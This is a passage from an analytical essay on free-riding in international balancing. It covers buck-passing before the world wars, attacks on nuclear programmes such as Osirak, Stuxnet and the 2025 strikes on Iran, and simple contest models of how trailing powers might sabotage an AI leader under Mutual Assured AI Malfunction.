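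Beliefs about defence may also have been an excuse for passing the buck. The French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on Germany would be slow and bloody, but told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that French leaders often used such assessments to justify a policy they already wanted, but maintain that the leaders also sincerely believed France and Britain could hold Germany off together.

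Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argued that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War. In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder replied that they had been explaining why the war spread across Europe, not why it began.

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, complained more broadly that scholars kept adding propositions to balancing theory to explain away its failures. A theory that allows for both buck-passing and chain-ganging can fit almost any behaviour unless it specifies in advance when each will occur. Christensen and Snyder did specify this, but they tested their conditions on the same two wars that had prompted the question.

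### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes resemble directed sabotage more closely than most balancing does. One state damages the programme, and every other state that feared the resulting weapons may benefit. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities.

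In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks up to about 2012 on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a plant in German-occupied Norway in the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in the 1991 Gulf War.

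Outside such wars, the survey describes four attacks. Israel acted alone against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, as did the United States against Iraq in 1993. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq together in 1998.

Governments also planned or discussed many attacks that they did not carry out. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969. Several governments looked for a partner, as the table shows.

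| Period | Country that wanted an attack | Partner it sought | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Soviet Union | United States | South Africa | The United States was unwilling, and no attack followed |
| 1977 | Israel | Iran | Iraq | Iran declined, and each later attacked alone |
| 1981 | Libya | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Israel | Neither was interested, and Libya did not attack |
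| 1980s | India | Israel | Pakistan | India abandoned its plans |
| 2007 | Israel | United States | Syria | The United States declined, and Israel attacked alone |

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but declined because he feared the political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. After Israel destroyed the reactor itself, few leaders condemned it, and some observers concluded that other governments secretly welcomed the result. If so, those governments benefited from an attack for which Israel had taken the risk.

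However, a state that refuses to help is not always free-riding. Iran had little interest in attacking Iraq in 1977, but Iraq's invasion in 1980 changed its stake, and Iran attacked Iraq's reactor within days.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme if they thought its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In individual cases, though, leaders cited these risks as a reason not to attack. India feared condemnation if it attacked Pakistan, and American officials thought the military risks of attacking China or North Korea were too great.

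A history of violent conflict is one of the main signs that a state will feel threatened enough to attack a rival's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann contrasts Iraq, which had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, with Algeria, which had never fought a major war against it. Israel attacked Iraq's programme but not Algeria's, even though Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons. The ability to attack also matters. South Africa's programme may have threatened Zambia, but Zambia could hardly have destroyed it alone.

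This pattern fits the prediction that the party with the most at stake acts if it can. It does not show that other states would have acted if they could not have relied on someone else.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iran had bombed it the previous September but caused only minor damage, so Israel still had a reason to act. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraqi nuclear weapons would have destroyed Israel. Of the two states that attacked Osirak, one was therefore at war with Iraq and the other believed its survival was at risk.

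Israel paid for the successful attack and took the military and diplomatic risks. The bombing killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had agreed to international inspections of the reactor, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said the bombing was also an attack on the agency's safeguards. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing.

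Yet the United States also appeared to benefit. Ten years later, it led a coalition against Iraq without facing an Iraqi nuclear weapon. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the task easier. Iran, which was at war with Iraq until 1988, also had reason to welcome the reactor's destruction.

These benefits may have been smaller than they seemed. According to an analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center, the attack made Iraq much more determined in its pursuit of nuclear weapons, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build them. On that view, the strike may have increased the danger to Iran, the Gulf states and the United States. The United States then bore much of the cost of bombing Iraq's facilities during the Gulf War and in 1993 and 1998.

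Researchers still disagree about the effect. Fuhrmann points to evidence that earlier strikes delayed their targets' programmes, and nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have progressed with its reactor intact. An attack can also delay a programme by destroying years of work and still persuade the victim to spend more on replacing it.

### The campaign against Iran

Destroying a single reactor was enough to set back Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981, just as one volunteer is enough in the volunteer's dilemma. For Iran, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to curtail the programme significantly, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom. Having more targets left more room for states to divide the work.

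In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has admitted responsibility. American officials reportedly hoped, among other things, that it would dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. A state may therefore help with sabotage both to weaken the target and to avoid being drawn into an ally's war.

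Some of Iran's neighbours wanted the United States to do more. Fuhrmann names King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia among those who supported military strikes, and Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites a 2010 newspaper report that Saudi Arabia had urged the United States to attack. Saudi Arabia would have gained from a weaker Iran while the United States took the military risk.

Economic sanctions spread the cost more widely, because each participating country gave up trade with Iran. But each was also tempted to keep trading while the others stopped. Savic and Shirkey note that the United States had to make deals with many states to keep the sanctions in place. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

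On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, military targets and senior commanders. Nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow, a plant near Qom buried too deep for Israel's bombs to reach. Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence, which made the American attack less dangerous. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

Israel, which saw a nuclear-armed Iran as a threat to its survival, acted first and suffered most of the retaliation, including Iranian missile strikes that killed about 30 people there. The United States had less at stake but had a capability that Israel lacked. A model in which both stakes and the burden of acting matter fits their roles better than one in which the most threatened state does everything.

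Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said during Israel's war with Iran that Israel was doing the dirty work for everyone. Saudi Arabia, which had restored diplomatic relations with Iran in 2023, condemned Israel's attack. We can't tell from its public position whether it privately welcomed the damage, because a government within range of Iranian missiles has good reason to condemn an attack even if it expects to benefit.

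The war also harmed states that had not started it. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, which had condemned Israel's attack. The missiles did little damage, but Qatar closed its airspace. A state that hosts an attacker's forces may therefore face retaliation even if it stays out of the fighting.

Countries that wanted to limit Iran's nuclear programme lost information about it in July 2025, when Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Two months later Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, adding to the pressure on Iran at much less risk than Israel or the United States had taken.

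### Weaker targets and many possible winners

The attackers in these cases were usually stronger than their targets. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it attacked Iraq and Iran, and experts widely believe that Israel did too. In the contest for nuclear weapons, both countries were leaders disrupting states that trailed them. A trailing state that attacks a leader usually has more to fear from retaliation and less chance of doing serious damage.

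Fuhrmann's survey also includes a few cases in which trailing states considered or attempted attacks on a leader. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona nuclear facility in 1967, and Libya hoped to attack it in 1981, but neither carried out an attack. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed. These cases are too few to show how often trailing states would attack a leader, or whether they would share the work.

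Nuclear weapons also differ from a prize that only one contestant can win, since India and Pakistan both acquired them. The states that attacked nuclear programs wanted to stop them but were not competing for a prize, and Israel came no closer to winning one by destroying Osirak. Konrad's small-number prediction is about rivals who want the prize themselves, so the nuclear record cannot be used to test it.

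Delay is also worth less when there is no final winner. Iraq could rebuild after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, so its opponents had to keep working to stop it. If only one state could ever obtain nuclear weapons, a delay of a few years might decide which state it was, and sabotage would be worth more to the others.

The record also leaves out some of the most relevant cases. Historians can count attacks that governments made or seriously discussed, but if every threatened state waited for another to propose one, there may be no plan or refusal to find.

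## What this implies for trailing AI powers

Superintelligence means an AI system vastly better than humans at nearly all thinking tasks. Several countries ended up with nuclear weapons, but a country that had superintelligence well before anyone else might keep its lead for good. The countries behind would then share an interest in slowing the leader down.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if any state bids for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacks can expect to be destroyed in return. The prospect of sabotage is supposed to deter states from making such a bid.

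For MAIM to work, the leader only has to believe that at least one rival will carry out sabotage. But if each rival would rather leave the sabotage to another, the leader may conclude that none will act, and the threat will not deter it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence and no other country has anything similar (about 70 per cent likely).
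2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives Delaney's overall figure of about 25 per cent. The first two steps alone give a 42 per cent chance that China delays the United States.

Free-riding affects the second step. Suppose another country felt just as threatened as China and was also 60 per cent likely to act. If the two decided independently, the chance that at least one acted would rise from 60 to 84 per cent. Free-riding would have to cut each country's chance of acting to below 37 per cent before the leader was safer facing both than facing China alone.

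Critics doubt that anyone would accept the consequences of carrying out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could disable the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects that sabotage would only delay a determined state. In the few tabletop exercises that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws on, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but development continued at a slower pace.

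Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would do much of the preparation anyway, because their agencies' job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt rivals' technology. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a leader even if the leader could never identify the saboteur. A saboteur that can stay hidden also has less retaliation to fear, and so less reason to leave the sabotage to others.

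But if sabotage only causes delay, someone has to keep carrying it out. The problem then looks more like the worked example, in which every contribution adds to the total, than the volunteer's dilemma, in which one act is enough.

### Models with only two powers

Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "rivals" in general, but most of the debate about MAIM concerns the United States and China. Delaney says the logic applies to any pair of rival countries. MIRI sets aside cases where a third party does the deterring.

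Recent formal models of the AI race also have two players. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each of two states chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and a larger lead makes victory more likely if both choose the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two competing economies a security payoff of

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where mᵢ is its own AI capability, mⱼ is its opponent's and ψ measures how much the opponent's capability threatens it. A country that pauses to improve safety falls behind if the other keeps racing, so both race and take too little care.

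A third economy would add a free-rider problem to this model. Suppose each economy's payoff falls by ψ times the capability of each of its two opponents, with ψ = 0.5. Reducing the leader's capability by one unit is then worth 0.5 to each trailing economy. If the reduction costs 0.8, neither will carry it out alone, although together they would gain 1. With only one trailing economy, a failure to sabotage would not be free-riding, because the sabotage would cost more than it was worth.

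*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* includes more than two kinds of power, but it works through scenarios rather than solving for how several saboteurs would divide the task. It predicts that superpowers behind in the race will attack the leader if they can see that waiting weakens their position, and that smaller powers can neither compete nor force a superpower to stop. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal model of three or more AI powers that can sabotage one another, so the predictions below come from applying general contest models to AI.

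### Who leads and who trails

In late 2026 the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. The rest of the world shared the remaining 10 per cent, including the European Union and the Gulf states, which CFR counts among the "middle AI powers".

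Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

China's shortage of chips will probably last for some years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios mean Nvidia would produce roughly 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times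 its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia.

Spending shows a similar gap. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites estimates that private AI investment in 2025 approached $286 billion in the United States and was $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match this spending.

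Russia is further behind. Delaney says it cannot compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja use it as their example of a powerful country with a weak AI programme.

### What each power wants

Applying the models requires knowing whether a trailing power wants to win the race, to stop this particular leader, or to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The table gives a rough judgement for each power. Governments may see their interests differently, and those interests could change quickly.

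| Power | Winning | Stopping the United States | Stopping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong interest | Strong if it expects a lasting American lead | Uncertain |
| Russia | Little prospect | Probably its main interest | Uncertain |
| Europe and other US allies | Little prospect | Weak while the alliance holds | Possibly strong |
| United Arab Emirates | Little prospect | Negative, because it has invested in American success | Uncertain |

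China's stake in stopping the United States depends on how permanent it thinks an American victory would be. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government that believes this has little reason to take great risks to stop its rival from getting ahead.

How much Russia has to fear from an AI leader depends partly on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade or coerce a state with well-protected nuclear forces. If Fearon is right, Russia and China have less to fear than countries without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine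 nuclear deterrence altogether. In that case Russia could lose more than most, since it would have neither competitive AI nor a dependable deterrent.

American allies have less reason to fear an American victory than a Chinese one. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would be in danger if the United States lost control of its AI systems. That gives them a reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but not necessarily a reason to sabotage the leader. If the United States would finish in two years and China in two and a half, removing the United States from the race would postpone the danger by only six months.

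According to Chatham House, the Emirates gave up the aim of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure. A country in this position loses if someone sabotages the leader, and might help defend it.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls a smaller power's alignment with a patron the "Vassal's Wager". The smaller power bets that its patron will win, keep control of its AI and then respect its partner's independence. If the patron broke its word after winning, the smaller power could do nothing about it.

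### What a trailing power would risk

The worked example did not include retaliation, which adds a one-off loss for any power that attacks the leader. As before, the leader is as strong as all its rivals combined and has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the prize is worth 100, and each unit of sabotage reduces the saboteur's payoff by 1.

Let S be a power's overall stake in reducing the leader's chance. It equals 100 times the power's share of the trailing rivals' combined strength, plus any stake it has in stopping this leader in particular. Acting alone, the power buys sabotage until the leader's chance has fallen from 1/2 to 1/√S. The reduction is worth S(1/2 − 1/√S), and the sabotage costs √S − 2. The difference is

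½(√S − 2)²

This is the largest loss from retaliation that the power would accept if S is above 4 and the power expects nobody else to act.

| Trailing power | Stake (S) | Leader's chance if it acts alone | Largest loss it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has three-quarters of the rivals' strength, cares only about winning | 75 | 11.5% | 22.2 |
| The same power, with an even chance of copying the leader afterwards | 50 | 14.1% | 12.9 |
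| One of four equal rivals, cares only about winning | 25 | 20% | 4.5 |
| Cannot win, loses 100 if the leader wins | 100 | 10% | 32 |
| Cannot win, loses 100 if either the leader or a strong runner-up wins | 25 | 20% | 4.5 |

In the second row, a successful copy is worth 50, so the runner-up loses less if the leader wins. In the last row, the runner-up has three-quarters of the trailing rivals' strength, so it gains three-quarters of whatever the leader loses. The power in that row fears the runner-up as much as it fears the leader, so it benefits only from the remaining quarter.

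Nobody can measure S for a real government, and the differences between the numbers in the table matter more than the numbers themselves. A strong runner-up would accept about five times as much retaliation as one of four equal rivals would.

The leader can also make sabotage more expensive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States deter attacks by making its AI industry more resilient. In the example, a power gives up on sabotage once the cost of a unit reaches S/4, which is 6.25 for each of the four equal rivals but 18.75 for the strong runner-up. Protection that deters several equal rivals may therefore fail to deter one strong runner-up.

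### One strong runner-up

The situation in late 2026 is closest to this case, with the United States leading and China far ahead of every other trailing power. If China cares mainly about winning, the models predict that it will sabotage the leader alone or that nobody will. A smaller power that also cared only about winning would leave the sabotage to China, because its own share of the benefit would be too small.

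The prediction depends mostly on whether China expects to recover if the United States reaches the goal first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might deliberately follow close behind, letting the United States get there first and expecting to make better use of the technology itself. China would then want to learn from American projects, and sabotaging them might be counterproductive.

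In the table, a 50 per cent chance of copying the leader reduces the loss that the runner-up would accept from 22.2 to 12.9. Better security could therefore make the runner-up harder to deter. If it cut the chance of a successful copy from 80 to 20 per cent, the loss needed to deter the runner-up would rise from about 8 to about 18. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

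Copying may not be enough, however. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has less computing power to run them on. Epoch AI's estimates support that concern. Even with a perfect copy of the leader's best system, a trailing country could run far fewer instances of it.

Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete. In the table, a power that cannot win but would lose 100 if the leader won would accept more retaliation than a runner-up that cares only about winning. If Russia were in that position, it would carry out all the sabotage in the model, and China's chance of winning would rise from 37.5 to 67.5 per cent without China facing any retaliation.

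This prediction may be wrong for two reasons. If a unit of sabotage cost Russia twice as much as it cost China, Russia would have the lower ratio of benefit to cost, and China would carry out the sabotage instead. China may also have a separate stake in stopping the United States, beyond its stake in winning. If that separate stake exceeded 25, China would again have the higher total stake.

Delay is also worth more to China than to Russia. If the United States would finish in 24 months and China in 30, setting the United States back eight months would make China the winner. Russia would gain six months before China became dominant. Those six months are worth a great risk to Russia only if it expects China to treat it much better than the United States would, or if the extra time could lead to an agreement that stops both.

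Fear of retaliation could still keep every power from acting. Delaney counts the danger of escalation and the lack of an obvious moment to act among the strongest reasons for China to hold back. AI improves in small steps, so a government can always wait a little longer. If there is more than one possible saboteur, it can also hope that another will act first.

The absence of any known campaign to stop American AI is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Governments might be waiting for one another to act, or they might see no emergency. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing yet believes a decisive moment is near.

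### Several near-equal trailing powers

Suppose instead that four powers of equal strength trail the leader. If it cared only about winning, each power acting alone would accept a loss of at most 4.5 from retaliation. The four would accept up to 32 if they acted together and shared the losses. If the threatened loss falls between those figures, the models predict that the powers will neglect sabotage, even though joint action would leave all four better off.

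If the four trailing powers must decide simultaneously whether to take on the whole task, they face a volunteer's dilemma when the threatened loss is below 4.5. A power that acts alone buys 3 units of sabotage, which lowers the leader's chance by an amount worth 7.5 to each of the four. The leader escapes sabotage 29 per cent of the time if it cannot retaliate, and 74 per cent of the time if it can inflict a loss of 3 on the attacker.

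The leader's threats deter much less if it can't identify its attacker. A threat to inflict a loss of 12 deters all four powers if the leader is sure to punish the right one. If it can't tell who is responsible and punishes one of the four at random, the attacker's expected loss is only 3, which is too small to deter it. Mueller considers attribution a serious problem for a country that relies on threats of punishment, because many forms of attack can remain secret.

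In this case, the outcome depends on what the powers want. Suppose each also has a stake of 50 in stopping this leader. Each power's overall stake then rises from 25 to 75, and it would accept a loss of 22.2, like the strong runner-up in the table. A shared fear of the leader can therefore make up for a divided field, and the powers only have to settle who acts. If they care only about winning, they need an enforceable agreement.

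This case does not describe states in 2026, because no other trailing country is close to China. It better describes the leading American companies. Mueller notes that most of the analysis of attacks between states also applies to AI companies attacking commercial rivals. If one of three companies damaged another, the third would gain without breaking any law, while only the attacker would face prosecution. The models predict that the companies will mostly leave each other's projects alone and invest in their own.

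### A runner-up as feared as the leader

Many countries would be as unhappy if China dominated AI as if the United States did, and some would be much unhappier with China. For these countries, sabotaging the leader mostly changes which of the two they have to fear.

In the earlier example with strengths of 4, 3 and 1, halving the leader's strength made the runner-up the favourite. If the weakest contestant stands for several harmless powers, the chance that the leader or the runner-up wins falls only from 87.5 to 83.3 per cent. If the harmless powers had no strength, that chance would not fall.

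The models therefore predict that third powers will neglect sabotage. The runner-up may still sabotage the leader for its own reasons, but the others would have little reason to help it or be grateful. This prediction depends on the assumption that the runner-up gains most of what the leader loses. If sabotage slowed the whole race, perhaps because the runner-up depended on copying the leader's work, third powers would gain more from it.

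A runner-up could make itself less frightening by accepting limits on its own AI. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also agree to restrain its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Other countries would also have more reason to support a runner-up that was trying to end the race rather than win it.

The models come close to implying that allies of the United States should help it rather than sabotage it. Forethought, a research group, advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States against China and to use its need for their help as leverage. This makes sense if they mainly fear China, but it would be a poor choice if they mainly feared that the winner, whoever it was, would lose control of its AI, because their help could make that happen sooner.

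### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers that want to stop both superpowers cannot do much separately. Suppose there are ten of them, none able to win the race and each with 20 to lose if the leader wins. One acting alone would accept losses from retaliation of only about 3. If all ten acted together and shared the losses, they would accept about 74 in total. The gap is larger than for four near-equal rivals because more countries share the losses and each benefits in full.

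The same coalition becomes much weaker if its members also fear the runner-up. If they feared it as much as the leader, and it gained three-quarters of what the leader lost, the ten together would accept only about 13. They would do better to put the same conditions on both superpowers, so that neither gained from the other's losses.

Campaigners have proposed an agreement of this kind, based on trade measures and escalating penalties for any country that develops dangerous AI. It would take effect only once its members accounted for at least a fifth of the world's economy and population, so that early members would not confront a superpower alone. Members would then impose each penalty together, which would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

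These terms address the problem of who goes first, but countries would still be tempted to stay out. A country that kept trading with the superpowers would avoid the cost of the penalties and still benefit if they worked. The proposal tries to discourage this by restricting trade with outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol does. That gets easier as the coalition grows. The restrictions are weakest at the start, when members have the most to lose from cutting themselves off from the United States or China.

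Existing institutions fall well short of this. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a loose network, including the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan, that shares information about AI risks but was not set up for political action. Chatham House wants to strengthen the network so it can respond to international crises. Sharing information could also help a future coalition, since countries that disagree about how close the leader is to superintelligence will disagree about when to act.

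MIRI argues that an agreement against superintelligence could work without worldwide membership if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Fewer countries would then have to cooperate, which helps with free-riding. But each essential member would also have more bargaining power, and a superpower could weaken the rest by winning over just one.

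In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI compares its plan to a military alliance and cites former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat. Such a threat would give every member a large stake in success, but it would not by itself stop members from leaving the most dangerous work to others, as allied countries have often done.

### An agreement between the leader and the runner-up

Talks between the United States and China could replace sabotage if both countries gained from an agreement. In the example with a leader of strength 4 and rivals of strength 3 and 1, when the stronger rival sabotages the leader, the leader loses 38.5 percentage points and the rival gains a net 22.2. A concession worth between 22.2 and 38.5 points to that rival would leave both better off than sabotage, as long as the leader gave up no more than the rival gained.

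*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two countries have a further reason to agree. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, winning the race to build it is very attractive, but the race is also extremely dangerous because it increases the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

The runner-up has to believe that the leader will keep its promises. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because the usual international pressures would no longer work on a country with a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways to make such promises more believable, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI systems behave, and using hardware that rules out certain capabilities. In the model, a believable promise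 reduces the runner-up's stake in stopping the leader, so it can prevent sabotage without any threat of retaliation.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The promise would bind each country's most capable potential saboteur, but it would not restrain Russia. It could give Russia more reason to commit sabotage, because Russia could no longer hope that China would do it.

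An agreement that merely lets the two leading countries advance together would be bad for the rest. In the example above, the weaker rival would also have gained from the runner-up's sabotage. A deal between the two strongest, which excludes the weaker rival, would take that benefit away.

An agreement to stop both projects would help everyone who fears superintelligence, including countries that contributed nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out MIRI's plan, relies on a coalition led by the United States and China to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their projects. These two countries would then bear most of the burden of providing a worldwide public good. That could still be worthwhile for them, because each would have a large stake in the result and few others could break the agreement.

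*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that coordination will become harder if more countries learn to develop advanced AI, because an agreement would have to satisfy all of them. It also warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military enforcement, although leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. Having more enforcers could also encourage free-riding, since each of ten countries could wait for the other nine to act, whereas each of two would know that the agreement will fail without its help.
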